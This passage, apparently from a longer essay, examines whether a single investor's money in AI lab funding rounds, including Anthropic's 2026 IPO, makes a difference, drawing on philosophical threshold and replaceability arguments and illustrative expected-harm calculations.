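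He also thinks people may have a duty to persuade others. Suppose the unwilling hiker keeps his water because he thinks it would only prolong the woman's suffering, and one of the others, a doctor, knows this is false. If the hiker might listen, the doctor should tell him. Similarly, an investor might have to try to talk the five waiting investors out of the round. If they all agreed, only nine orders would be left. This duty also depends on a good enough chance of success, and five people eager to buy may be hard to persuade.

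### Being ready to do one's part

Suppose two investors are each willing to pay for the whole of a dangerous project. If either declined, the other would pay, so each can defend investing by saying that it makes no difference. Yet together they could prevent the harm by both staying out. The philosopher Felix Pinkert, who thinks such replacement is common in markets, argues that people must both choose the best act given what others will do and be disposed to do their part if the others would do theirs.

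In the test round, this demand doesn't rule out the investment. An investor may still buy shares if they would have stayed out had enough of the others been ready to do the same. Investors can check this by asking whether they would have bought the shares if nobody else had wanted them. Someone who would have bought them anyway, for the profit, doesn't meet the demand, but someone who invests only to keep careless investors out does, because without other buyers there would be no careless investors to keep out.

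People often respond to the replaceability claim by suspecting that the investor would have bought the shares regardless, and Pinkert's demand fits that reaction. But outsiders can't easily check what someone would have done. And two investors who would each stay out if the other did may both keep investing, because neither knows that the other is willing to stop. They would have to talk to each other, so Hindriks's duty to persuade is useful here.

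### Choosing for every similar investor

Tallinn accepted that the criticism of his investments was fair from the point of view of functional decision theory. On this theory, people should choose as though their choice also determined the choices of everyone who reasons the same way. He said he used the name loosely, to mean thinking about policies for similar people instead of single acts.

The theory is most persuasive for exact copies. Imagine two copies of a computer program in separate rooms, each deciding whether to fund a dangerous project that needs only one funder. Neither can affect the other, so each could reason that the other might pay anyway. But the copies will make the same choice, so if one refuses, both do, and the project gets no money.

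How far this applies to the test round depends on how many investors' choices go together:

| Investors who would all stay out together | Orders left | Unfilled places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 10 |

With six or more, the investment does make a difference in this broader sense, and the investor should stay out. The substitutes seemed certain only because we assumed they would still buy if this investor didn't. That assumption is reasonable if the investor drops out for lack of cash, but less so if the reason is an argument about AI risk that the substitutes would also find convincing.

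Dai, whom Tallinn had cited as an example of someone who declined, didn't endorse this use of the theory. Dai's best guess was that different people's choices are connected very little in the way the theory requires, because people don't follow clean decision theories and differ in their risk tolerance, their moral views, and their beliefs about AI safety and other people's intentions. Dai suspected that a person's decisions might be truly linked only to those of their copies in other possible universes. In practice, Dai relied mostly on a mix of other views, including standard game theory and common-sense ethics.

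The two men's own choices give Dai's doubt some support. Tallinn thought they plausibly belonged to the same group of similar decision-makers, but one invested in Anthropic's first round and the other did not. Another participant in the discussion added that the theory can link a person only to others who accept it. If someone stays out of a round because of the theory, investors who have never heard of it will invest as before.

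A different participant suggested that the links could be a matter of degree, which would turn the argument into one about expected difference. Suppose each of the other 14 investors independently has a 10% chance of being linked to this one. The round falls short only if at least five of them are linked, and the chance of that is about 0.9%. If each investor's chance of being linked is 1%, the chance of a shortfall drops to about one in 5 million. Nobody has measured these links, so an investor who accepts the theory could defend either figure, or one far outside that range.

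People can also think about policies without supposing that anyone's choices are linked. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Nefsky argues that the result depends on how one describes the principle. People can't consistently will that everyone refuse to help those in need, but keeping a pint of water counts as refusing to help only if the pint would have helped. The same difficulty arises when an investor expects a substitute. "Fund dangerous labs" is a bad policy for everyone to follow, but the investor will describe the policy as "take a place that someone else would certainly have taken", and Kant's test alone doesn't settle which description is right.

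## How far one contribution's expected effect falls below the average

Kagan put the chance that one purchase triggers an order for *n* chickens at 1 in *n*, which gives it the same expected effect as the average purchase. His critics accept that thresholds exist but think the chance of reaching one is often far below 1 in *n*. Many philosophers turned to principles about fairness and participation because they doubted that one person's purchase has any real expected effect on a large market. If one investment likewise has no real expected effect on a large funding round, the threshold argument fails even for an investor whom nobody would replace.

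### T-shirts and chicken sandwiches

A buffer is slack, such as unsold stock, that can absorb a change in one person's actions before it affects the outcome. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, gives the example of Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement and sells them online. For many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. The shirts cost him very little, so he prints 20,000 at the start of each month and sells the leftovers to a neighbor as stove fuel. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next one.

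Crossing that threshold adds 5,000 shirts, so Kagan's reasoning seems to give each buyer a 1 in 5,000 chance of adding 5,000. But a purchase triggers the bigger print run only if other people buy exactly 18,000 shirts that month, and anyone who knows Richard's sales record will think that extremely unlikely. Suppose his monthly sales follow a bell curve centered on 15,000 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 500, so that about 95% of months fall between 14,000 and 16,000. The threshold is then six standard deviations above a typical month:

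Chance that others buy exactly 18,000 shirts = about 1 in 82 billion

Expected extra shirts = 5,000 ÷ 82 billion = about 0.00000006

Budolfson concludes that the chance of making a difference depends much more on how far the total is likely to be from a threshold than on how many people take part.

Uneven demand doesn't always lower the expected effect so drastically. In *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy*, Michaelson imagines a butcher who orders another 25 chickens on any day he sells 23. The number that other customers buy follows the total of two twelve-sided dice, so very busy days are much rarer than average ones. A shopper has a 1 in 48 chance of buying the twenty-third chicken, because 3 of the 144 possible rolls add up to 22. The expected harm is therefore 25/48, or about half a chicken, though Michaelson infers that a shopper who knows how demand varies should expect to do far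 less harm than killing one chicken. If the butcher reordered after 14 sales instead, the chance would be 1 in 12 and the expected harm about two chickens. Knowing roughly what other people will buy can therefore raise the estimate as well as lower it.

Chignell (2020), in *Hope and Despair at the Kantian Chicken Factory*, describes a fast-food chain that gets about 20 sandwiches from each bird. It orders a million chickens a month to meet a demand of just under 20 million sandwiches. As long as it sells at least 19.9 million, it keeps the order the same and throws out or donates what is left, and sales have stayed in that range every month for ten years. If they fell below it, the chain would order 5,000 fewer birds, and it has a similar threshold every 100,000 sandwiches further down. The average effect is easy to work out:

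5,000 chickens ÷ 100,000 sandwiches = 1/20 of a chicken per sandwich

Chignell argues that the expected effect of buying one sandwich is far below the average, because after ten years of steady sales a customer can be fairly sure that this month's sales will stay in the usual range. The chain's suppliers, the farmers and the hatcheries probably have their own buffers.

However, ten years is only 120 months, too few to show that the chance of a bad month is below about 1%. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, calculate that even in this example, buying 20 sandwiches adds more than 0.08 chickens on average. If a chicken's suffering is more than 12 times as great as the pleasure of 20 sandwiches, a customer who judges by expected results should still skip them. Isaacs and colleagues accept that a steady record of a hundred years would make the example stronger.

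### What slack tells a shopper

The customer in Budolfson's and Chignell's examples has a great deal of information. *Against Inefficacy Objections* (McMullen and Halteman, 2018) argues that real shoppers know the meat industry has buffers but have little idea how close their own purchase is to a threshold.

McMullen, an economist, and Halteman, a philosopher, describe two ways a buffer can work. An egg producer might restock a local warehouse only when it is almost empty. Customers then have to buy a warehouse full of eggs to trigger a delivery, but the delivery is also a warehouse full, so this buffer is a large threshold of the kind Kagan had in mind. A buffer can also be a constant amount of waste, which doesn't depend on whether a customer buys a chicken. Isaacs and colleagues illustrate this with two grocery stores. One orders exactly as many chickens as it expects to sell, and the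 other orders a thousand more and throws away the surplus. The second store wastes more, but one extra sale changes the next order by the same amount at both stores.

Hedden adds that buffers push thresholds further apart rather than removing them. Each purchase is then less likely to cross one, but a crossing usually has a larger effect. Budolfson doubts that the larger effect makes up for the smaller chance. He points out that cattle ranchers tend to raise as many animals as they can afford to feed, so even if one purchase raised the price of cattle by a cent, they would hardly change the size of their herds.

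McMullen and Halteman answer that this describes a typical rancher, whereas a market adjusts through its least profitable producers. In a competitive industry, some farms are always close to going out of business, and a slightly lower price pushes a few of them out. When demand for chicken falls, a farmer may go without a contract for a season or wait longer for the next delivery of chicks. An average chicken farm raises about 329,000 birds a year, so a one-day delay means roughly 900 fewer birds. If that is the smallest change a distributor makes, each purchase has about a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 birds.

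Budolfson also argues that signals fade as they pass along the supply chain. If every stage has some slack, he thinks, the chance that one purchase affects a farm quickly becomes almost infinitesimal. Similarly, he says that when one household switches off its lights, the effect is too small for a power station to measure. Chappell, in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm*, calls this reasoning the "chunky fallacy" because it treats a system as responding to large changes but not small ones, although enough small changes add up to a large one.

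Isaacs and colleagues imagine a supply chain in which stores report their sales by carrier pigeon, and only 10% of the pigeons arrive. Wholesalers pass on the news by skywriting, which also works only 10% of the time. This cuts the expected effect of a single purchase to 1% of what it would otherwise be, but it cuts the average effect of a million purchases by the same proportion. If a million purchases do change how many chickens farms raise, signals can't be disappearing at anywhere near the rate Budolfson suggests.

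### From a million purchases to one

There is good evidence that large changes in demand affect how many chickens farms raise. When restaurant sales collapsed early in the COVID-19 pandemic, one American chicken processor smashed 750,000 unhatched eggs a week. Isaacs and colleagues cite a more general estimate by the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, which implies that farms raise about 0.76 extra chickens for each extra chicken people buy, or about 760,000 for a million extra purchases. The ratio is below one because higher demand raises the price, which leads some other customers to buy less.

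McMullen and Halteman expect the figure to be closer to one in the long run, because they think the price of chicken eventually depends on farmers' costs more than on demand. But neither their case against Budolfson nor the moral argument requires every bird sold to be replaced one-to-one. As Isaacs and colleagues note, an effect of 0.25 would be like cutting a chicken's time on the farm from 40 days to 10, and its suffering would still not be trivial.

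To estimate the effect of one purchase from the effect of a million, Isaacs and colleagues first argue from parity, meaning that a shopper's purchase has about the same expected effect as the other purchases would. The effects of the million purchases, taken one after another, add up to 760,000 chickens. If every purchase added less than 0.76 chickens, the total would be less than 760,000. So one shopper's purchase can have a negligible effect only if it is much less effective than some of the others.

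It is hard to see why a million extra chicken purchases, scattered across the United States in one week, would greatly change the effect of buying one chicken. They would add fewer than three purchases per supermarket, and the average supermarket sells meat from more than a thousand chickens a week. For them to make a large difference, the effect of buying a chicken at one store would have to depend on two or three other sales there, or on sales at thousands of stores far away.

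Parity fails in Chignell's example. If the chain expects to sell about 19.95 million sandwiches, one more order is very unlikely to matter, but it would be much more likely to matter if customers had already bought 50,000 extra. Isaacs and colleagues reply that the example models a market with a single seller, whereas the real market is more like a million separate stores. They accept that an employee who knows one store's sales and ordering policy might conclude that buying a chicken there is especially unlikely to make a difference, and so has a much lower expected effect than buying one elsewhere.

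Their other argument allows production to respond to demand as unevenly as Budolfson likes. Let *P*(*n*) be the probability that other people buy *n* chickens this year, and let *f*(*n*) be the number of chickens that farms can be expected to raise when total purchases are *n*. Then:

Expected effect of one purchase = the sum, over every *n*, of *P*(*n*) × (*f*(*n* + 1) − *f*(*n*))

Suppose a shopper thinks every total between 9 and 10 billion is equally likely. The expected effect is then the average of a billion separate steps. Most of the steps may be zero and a few may be huge, but together they add up to the whole difference in production between 9 and 10 billion purchases:

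Expected effect of one purchase = (*f*(10 billion) − *f*(9 billion)) ÷ 1 billion

The expected effect of one purchase is the average effect of a billion purchases, because a shopper doesn't know whether the next purchase will cross a threshold or have no effect.

A real shopper won't think every total equally likely, so Isaacs and colleagues prove a lower limit for other cases. It holds if producers never respond to higher demand by raising fewer chickens:

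Expected effect of one purchase ≥ (expected effect of *N* purchases ÷ *N*) − *b* × *t*

Here *b* is an upper limit on how many chickens each of the *N* purchases could add on average, whatever the total is. The number *t*, called tightness, measures how sharply the probabilities bunch together. For a distribution with one peak, *t* is the probability that the total falls within an interval of length *N* around the peak. The proof splits the distribution into a spread-out part and a leftover spike with probability *t*. The thresholds average out over the spread-out part, as they did when every total was equally likely. The spike might lie where a purchase has no effect, but that can lower the result by at most *b* × *t*.

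For example, suppose the shopper expects people to buy 9.6 billion chickens, with a standard deviation of 10 million, which amounts to 95% confidence that the total is between 9.58 and 9.62 billion. If *N* is a million, *t* is about 0.04. Isaacs and colleagues set *b* at 2, assuming that a million purchases never add more than two million chickens:

Expected effect of one purchase ≥ 0.76 − 0.04 × 2 = 0.68 chickens

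They say not to take the exact number literally, but it is far from zero, even though this shopper knows the size of the national market to within a fraction of a percent.

The limit becomes useless when someone's uncertainty about the total is very small compared with the distance between thresholds. A customer at Chignell's chain would have to be more than 99% sure that sales will use between 996,000 and 999,000 birds for a purchase to have an expected effect below 0.001 chickens. Hedden agrees that the threshold argument fails for people who know both where the thresholds are and roughly what everyone else will do; knowing only one of these isn't enough to make it fail.

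Chignell thinks a customer doesn't need to know this much, and only has to recognize that the chance of being at a threshold is extremely small. But Kagan's argument already allowed for a small chance, since a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 birds is still an expected effect of one bird. The evidence favors Isaacs and colleagues about ordinary shoppers, but Budolfson is right that the threshold argument can't establish their conclusion without facts about the market and what the shopper knows.

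### When the buffer defeats the whole group

Some buffers are too large for even a sizable group to overcome. Chappell argues that this isn't a special problem for people who judge acts by their results, because the group then has no more reason to abstain than each member does. Suppose Chignell's chain sells 19.95 million sandwiches a month, and sales must fall by just over 50,000 before it orders fewer chickens. If only 1,000 customers would give up their monthly sandwich, even for a good moral reason, they can't save a single chicken even if they all do so.

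If 200,000 people give up the sandwich, sales fall to 19.75 million and cross two thresholds, and the chain orders 10,000 fewer chickens. That is 1/20 of a chicken per sandwich given up, the same as the average effect. Chappell thinks that members of a group willing to give it up, if the group is large enough to breach the buffer, no longer have good reason to be so confident that the buffer will hold.

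That is less certain, because the 200,000 buyers might all be willing to stop. But each might know that the others are still buying because they think stopping is pointless. Each would then be right that giving up one sandwich changes nothing, although together they could spare 10,000 birds. They would need some sign that the others were about to stop, such as a public boycott. Chappell's comparison is still useful for investors, because the money that worried people might withhold may be only a small part of a large funding round.

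### A round that needs $500 million

Suppose a lab's funding round closes only if it reaches $500 million, and otherwise the lab returns all the money. An investor is deciding whether to put in $10 million. That money determines whether the round closes only if the others bring at least $490 million but less than $500 million. The chance of this is roughly:

Chance of being pivotal = $10 million × probability density of the others' total at $500 million

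The density is the probability per dollar at that point on the curve. If the investor expects the others to bring $600 million, with a standard deviation of $100 million, the density is about 0.00242 per million dollars, and the investor's chance of being pivotal is about 2.4%. (Measuring the whole interval from $490 million to $500 million gives 2.3%.) That chance is slightly higher than the investor's 2% share of the minimum. Multiplying 2.4% by the $500 million at stake gives an expected effect of about $12 million, more than the $10 million the investor is putting in.

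In a close election, as with the butcher who reorders after 14 sales, the threshold is close to the total people expect. *Utilitarianism and Voting* argues that in a competitive election with *N* voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is often greater than 1/*N*. Barnett defends voting on similar grounds in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*.

A round with far more money on offer is very different. If the others are likely to bring $3.5 billion, with a standard deviation of $500 million, the minimum is six standard deviations below the expected total, and the chance of being pivotal falls to about one in eight billion. The table gives the chance for four rounds with the same $500 million minimum:

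| Expected from others | Standard deviation | Chance that $10 million is pivotal | Chance × $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $100 million | 4.0% | $20 million |
| $600 million | $100 million | 2.4% | $12 million |
| $800 million | $100 million | 0.044% | $220,000 |
| $3.5 billion | $500 million | About 1 in 8 billion | 6 cents |

Being less sure of the total raises the expected effect less here than it does in the chicken example. The chicken market has many thresholds, so a very unsure shopper is still likely to be somewhere among them, but this round has only one. With a bell curve centered on $3.5 billion, the chance of being pivotal can't exceed about 0.08% however wide the curve is, because a wider curve also spreads its probability over more totals that are nowhere near the minimum. Even at that maximum, the expected effect is about $400,000, or 4% of the investment.

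The average effect that Isaacs and colleagues start from is also missing here. In their argument, a million purchases together have a large effect, and each purchase has a share of that effect. In the $3.5 billion round, other investors could withdraw $1 billion without putting the minimum at risk. If everyone who might stay out because of AI risk has $200 million between them, they can't stop the round from closing even by acting together. Withholding the same $200 million would probably stop a round that expected $600 million in total.

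But the figure of one in eight billion is too precise to believe. It relies on the far edge of a bell curve, and such estimates can go badly wrong. *Utilitarianism and Voting* rejects one that made an election upset as unlikely as a one-in-a-million event happening 442 times in a row. A stock market crash or a scandal could scare off many investors at once. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 of something like that, and that it would leave the others' total anywhere from zero to $1 billion with equal probability:

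Chance of being pivotal = 1/1,000 × ($10 million ÷ $1 billion) = 1 in 100,000

Expected effect = $500 million ÷ 100,000 = $5,000

This $5,000 is more than 80,000 times the bell-curve figure, but only a two-thousandth of what the investor puts in. In the earlier example, where $10 million of extra computing power meant 800 expected deaths, $5,000 would mean 0.4 expected deaths. An investor could reasonably say that the threshold argument has very little force here compared with the $600 million round, but not that it has none.

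### What an investor can learn from the order book

Investors can know much more about a round than shoppers know about the chicken market. Banks that sell shares keep an order book, which records how much each investor has offered to buy and at what price. A lead investor in a private round may have a similar list of commitments. An investor who knows the minimum and has seen firm orders for seven times that amount has the detailed knowledge that Hedden thinks shoppers lack. The threshold argument then gives that investor almost no reason to think their money will affect whether the round closes.

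Even an investor who hasn't seen the orders may have some reason to think their total is far from the minimum. Hedden notes that the threshold argument would fail if suppliers kept demand well away from the thresholds. He sees little sign of this in farming, where many producers act independently and none controls the total. But a share sale has one seller, which can set a minimum well below what it expects to raise, or wait to announce the sale until it has enough commitments.

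Hearing that a round is "oversubscribed" is much weaker evidence than seeing the orders. The person who says it may want to sell the shares, and the word doesn't show whether orders exceed the offer by 5% or by 500%. Some orders may not be firm, and investors who expect to receive only part of their order may order more than they want. An early backer may also have to commit before there is any order book, when the round could easily fall short and other investors are waiting to see who joins.

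A minimum may also be less strict than it sounds. Anthropic's founders reportedly hoped to raise $500 million in 2021 but went ahead with $124 million. If a lab would accept a smaller round, no single dollar determines whether it gets everything or nothing, so the calculation above doesn't apply.

Even if a full order book shows that a round would close without one investor's $10 million, the lab might raise $3.49 billion instead of $3.5 billion. Whether it would still raise the full amount depends on whether it limits the size of the round, and on whether investors who wanted more shares would buy this investor's share at the same price.

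## What one investor's withdrawal changes in a funding round

Investors in Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 ordered several times as many shares as were for sale. If one buyer had dropped out, others would have taken the shares. But Anthropic hadn't fixed the size of the sale or the price when it began taking orders. It raised both once it saw the demand, and the offering brought in about $17 billion more than its planned maximum. So an order could have added to the money raised even though the sale would have gone ahead without it.

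Pass-through is a measure of this effect. It is the expected number of extra dollars that reach the lab for each dollar this investor puts in, after counting how others react:

Pass-through = (expected total with the investment − expected total without it) ÷ amount invested

Pass-through is zero if others would replace all of the money and one if nobody would replace any of it. The measure counts only dollars, so it leaves out the kind of public approval that Wei Dai didn't want to give Anthropic in 2021.

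### How demand changed Anthropic's offering

On November 10, Anthropic and some existing shareholders offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for a total of at most $64.35 billion. Orders reached about twice the shares on offer by the end of that day, six times by Thursday and close to seven times by Sunday, according to Reuters and Bloomberg reports cited in *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX's pace* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, also reports the sixfold figure.

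*Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (Ehsan, 2026) reports about $400 billion in orders from institutions such as investment funds and close to $100 billion from individuals. The total of nearly $500 billion is 7.8 times the planned maximum, while Bloomberg's "close to seven times" implies about $450 billion. After the sale, *Anthropic's listing draws massive interest from S'pore retail investors* (Lim, 2026) described the offering as six to seven times oversubscribed, which fits $500 billion when compared with the stock actually sold. The multiples are better supported than the dollar total, but an error of $50 billion would hardly affect the argument.

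On November 18, Anthropic increased the sale to 980 million shares and set the price at $83, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). That came to $81.3 billion. The increase over the planned maximum has two parts:

155 million more shares × $78 = $12.1 billion

980 million shares × $5 more per share = $4.9 billion

Total increase = $17.0 billion

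The underwriters also had an option to buy another 147 million shares from Anthropic at $83. Banks usually sell these extra shares to investors at the start, then buy them back on the exchange if the price falls or use the option if it rises. Anthropic's stock rose sharply at the open (Euronews, 2026, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*) and finished the day 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The banks used the whole option, which brought the offering to $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately.

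Because of the option, purchases on the exchange play a small part in the company's fundraising. If enough people had refused to buy on the first day, the price might have fallen below $83, and Anthropic would have lost up to $12.2 billion. But the price closed more than $14 above that level, so no ordinary purchase came close to determining whether Anthropic lost the money.

No single order decided whether Anthropic's IPO happened. Within a day, investors had ordered twice the planned number of shares. Several ordered $10 billion or more each, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO Draws $10 Billion-Plus Orders, Pricing at Top of Range* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. An order of $10 billion was only about 2% of the total. The banks refused orders from institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong, partly because of American defense-trade rules, and still sold more shares than planned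 at a higher price.

The calculation for a round that closes only if it reaches a minimum therefore barely applies to this sale. Any effect an ordinary buyer had was on the number of shares or the price.

### Three cents or twenty-one cents

A crude way to estimate that effect is to divide the extra $17 billion among the investors whose demand made it possible:

$17.0 billion ÷ $500 billion ordered = about 3 cents per dollar ordered

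$17.0 billion ÷ $81.3 billion sold = about 21 cents per dollar sold

The two results differ because investors ordered about six dollars of stock for every dollar they received. An investor who received $10 million of shares would have ordered about $61 million on average. Either way, that investor's part of the increase is about $2.1 million.

The ratio doesn't establish that pass-through was 0.21, because it doesn't show what would have happened if one buyer had left. The orders weren't binding, and fund managers had padded them. If investors wanted only half as much as they ordered, the 3 cents would become 7.

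The planned amount is also a doubtful starting point. Measured from the bottom of the price range, the plan was to raise $57.75 billion, and the increase was $23.6 billion, or 29 cents per dollar sold. Some companies deliberately set low terms and expect to raise them later. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which was less than some investors had expected. If it always meant to raise the price, the plan already included some of the $17 billion. If the company had expected less interest, it would have planned a smaller sale, so the ratio may also understate demand's contribution.

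Most importantly, 21 cents is an average over everyone who bought. The banks might have chosen the same price and number of shares for any total above $400 billion. In that case the last $100 billion of orders added nothing, although the average would still be 21 cents. To work out the effect of leaving, a buyer needs to know how the banks would have reacted to slightly smaller demand.

One way to judge which figures are plausible is to convert them into changes in the share price. With 980 million shares, a price one cent higher brings in $9.8 million. So a $10 million purchase has a pass-through of one if it raises the price by about a cent. The banks chose a price in whole dollars, and an extra dollar per share was worth $980 million. If they would only have moved the price by a dollar at a time, a purchase had some small chance of tipping them from one price to the next:

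| Pass-through of a $10 million purchase | Extra money raised | Average rise in the share price | Chance of tipping a $1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $500,000 | 0.05 cents | 1 in 1,960 |
| 0.2 | $2 million | 0.2 cents | 1 in 490 |
| 1 | $10 million | 1 cent | 1 in 98 |

A price change of a fifth of a cent, which nobody would notice, is worth $2 million across the whole offering. That money comes from the other buyers, who each pay slightly more. An investor can therefore add to what a lab raises even when somebody else is ready to buy the same shares.

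How far the price moves depends on how eager the other buyers are. Imagine that a company sells a fixed number of shares at the highest price at which it can sell them all, and that a price cut of 1% would make investors want 5% more shares. If someone who was going to buy 1% of the shares leaves, the price has to fall by only 0.2% for the others to take them. The company loses 0.2% of its proceeds, which is a fifth of what the missing buyer would have paid:

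Pass-through = 1% ÷ (percentage rise in demand when the price falls by 1%)

Pass-through = 1% ÷ 5% = 0.2

If the same price cut made investors want 20% more shares, pass-through would be 0.05. Pass-through is close to zero only if a very small discount brings in many more orders.

Anthropic's banks didn't charge the highest price they could, as the first day's trading shows, so they might well have kept the price at $83 after losing a few buyers. But the person who took over a missing buyer's shares might otherwise have bought on the exchange the next morning. The lost demand would then have slightly lowered the trading price instead of the offer price, affecting Anthropic only indirectly. For an ordinary buyer in this offering, a pass-through of a few cents per dollar therefore seems more plausible than 21 cents, though nobody has measured it.

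### The first backers

An early round has no such crowd of buyers. Take a $124 million round, the size of Anthropic's first, in which the lead investor puts in $40 million. How much Jaan Tallinn put in as the real lead isn't part of this example, and all the probabilities are invented. If the lead withdraws, there is a 60% chance that others replace all the money, a 30% chance that the round closes $40 million smaller, and a 10% chance that it collapses:

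Expected loss = (0.6 × $0) + (0.3 × $40 million) + (0.1 × $124 million) = $24.4 million

Pass-through = $24.4 million ÷ $40 million = 0.61

If the chance of collapse is 30% and the chance of full replacement is 40%, the expected loss is $49.2 million and pass-through rises to 1.23. A lead investor's pass-through can exceed one because other investors' money may depend on the lead's decision. The dispute over whether venture capital firms would have replaced Anthropic's early backers is about these probabilities. Tallinn's confidence that they would have implies a pass-through near zero, while Anj Midha's account of 21 refusals suggests a higher one.

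The same disagreement came up in an online discussion about whether ordinary people should invest in AI. One participant argued that a lab which receives money from one investor will choose to raise less from others, so its total goes up by less than the investment. Another thought this was backwards, because investors follow one another and each dollar tends to attract more. The first argument fits a funding round in which investors offer more than the company can accept, while the second fits a new company whose potential backers are waiting for someone else to invest first.

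Donations raise a further difficulty because the donor's main aim may be influence. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker worried about AI risk, gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and received a seat on its board. The grant was meant mainly to gain influence at OpenAI, not to supply money it lacked. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, later defended the grant partly on these grounds in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He also thought OpenAI was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place.

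One defender of the grant argued that the money itself hardly mattered in the end. This commenter thought the people concerned about AI who went to work at OpenAI mattered far more, and had perhaps brought powerful AI six months to three years closer. The grant may have encouraged some of them to join by seeming to endorse OpenAI, though the commenter didn't think it was responsible for most of them. If that is right, pass-through could capture only a small part of the grant's effect, even if it was one, meaning nobody else would have offered the $30 million.

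### Large companies and small buyers

Labs now raise far more than any early backer could supply. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, two months before Anthropic's $65 billion round, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). With the money Anthropic received in November, the two companies took in about $305 billion in nine months. A $10 million investment would have supplied about one part in 30,000 of that. A stock market listing also opens a company to the widest possible range of investors, so each becomes easier to replace (Fortune, 2026).

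A very large buyer's withdrawal could make more of a difference. Nvidia, which makes the chips that many AI models run on, agreed to buy about $10 billion of the $26 billion in Anthropic stock sold privately, or about 120 million shares at $83 each. The banks had just added 155 million shares to the public sale while raising the price, so they could probably have sold Nvidia's portion to the public as well. But they might have had to accept a slightly lower price for the whole offering, and a reduction of $1 a share would have cost $980 million, or nearly 10 cents for each dollar of Nvidia's investment.

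But Nvidia was also a supplier, and Anthropic had committed tens of billions of dollars to deals that gave it access to Nvidia's most advanced chips. If an investment helps a lab get chips sooner, another buyer's cash isn't a full substitute for it. Anthropic had also disclosed the private sale in its filings before the banks stopped taking orders, and the presence of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia may have reassured other investors. A withdrawal by one of these companies would have been news, unlike a pension fund quietly cutting its order.

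Anthropic set aside a much smaller part of the offering for individuals buying through brokers, up to 20% of the shares, or about $16.3 billion before the underwriters' option. These individuals ordered close to $100 billion, about six times as much. If one of them had cancelled a $10,000 order, the shares would have gone to another.

A small order can have the same pass-through as a large one. If a $10 million purchase has a 1 in 490 chance of raising the price by a dollar, a $10,000 purchase might have a thousandth of that chance. The expected extra money would also be a thousand times smaller, so pass-through would still be 0.2. It would be lower only if the banks gave less weight to individuals' orders when they set the price, which is quite possible because an order from a large fund gives them more information about what the company is worth.

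Individuals' enthusiasm for the shares doesn't automatically make each of them easy to replace. *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) reports that an analyst at PitchBook, a financial data company, described individuals' money as "less sensitive to price". If the remaining buyers care little about price, a small discount won't persuade them to take many more shares, so the price has to fall further to replace someone who leaves.

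### Buying from another shareholder

Someone who buys existing shares gives the lab no cash, but may raise the share price a little. A participant in *Ethical AI investments?*, an online discussion, tried to work out how much this matters for Microsoft, and began by arguing that a dollar spent on the stock can't be worth more than a dollar to the company. If every $1,000 purchase made Microsoft more than $1,000 richer, it could profit by buying its own shares, and it would keep doing so until the opportunity disappeared.

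The participant expected the true effect to be much smaller and estimated it through the cost of borrowing. With Microsoft's shares at about $300, suppose that it could borrow at 2% interest, and that a $200 fall in the share price would raise this to 4%. Each cent off the price then adds 0.0001 percentage points. The company had about $60 billion of debt:

$60 billion × 0.000001 = $60,000 a year

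Selling $300,000 of stock might lower the price by a cent for a month, which would cost Microsoft one-twelfth of that, or $5,000. If a tenth of the company's spending went to AI, its AI budget would fall by $500:

$5,000 ÷ $300,000 = about 1.7 cents per dollar of stock sold

$500 ÷ $300,000 = about 0.17 cents per dollar of stock sold

The participant admitted that almost every input is a guess, and a one-cent fall that lasts a month is probably too large. The participant had first suggested that small investors could treat their effect as zero, then made this estimate after someone objected that a low probability of making a difference doesn't imply a negligible expected effect. The participant was comfortable calling the result, $500, negligible.

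Even the direction of the effect is uncertain for Microsoft, because it had been buying back more shares than it issued, and a lower share price makes buybacks cheaper. Anthropic had a net loss of almost $42 billion in 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and a company that depends on outside money is more likely to sell new shares, which raise more money when the share price is high. So buying Anthropic's existing shares may have a higher pass-through than buying Microsoft's, but still a much lower one than backing a new lab that is struggling to raise money.

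### From dollars to expected deaths

Pass-through makes it possible to adjust the earlier estimate of deaths for the chance that other people would have supplied the money:

Expected harm = amount × pass-through × added risk per dollar × people at risk

Three of the inputs here are assumptions for illustration. The investor puts in $10 million. Each extra $100 billion for the lab raises the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points. And 8 billion people are at risk. The middle assumption matters most and has the least evidence behind it. It is the same rate as in the example of the billion-dollar blocks of computing power:

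Added risk per dollar = 0.001 ÷ $100 billion = 1 in 100 trillion

Expected harm at a pass-through of 1 = $10 million × 1/100 trillion × 8 billion = 800 deaths

Pass-through is also an assumption, so the table gives four values:

| Pass-through | Extra money for the lab | Expected deaths | Where it might apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0 | Others replace every dollar on the same terms |
| 0.05 | $500,000 | 40 | An ordinary purchase in a heavily oversubscribed offering |
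| 0.2 | $2 million | 160 | The crude ratio from Anthropic's offering, taken at face value |
| 1 | $10 million | 800 | A round in which nobody else would invest more |

At a pass-through of 0.05, other investors replace 95% of the money, and the investment still leads to 40 expected deaths. For that number to fall below one, the pass-through would have to be below 0.00125, meaning that the lab could expect to end up with less than $12,500 extra for every $10 million invested. That might be true, but an oversubscribed sale isn't enough to show it.

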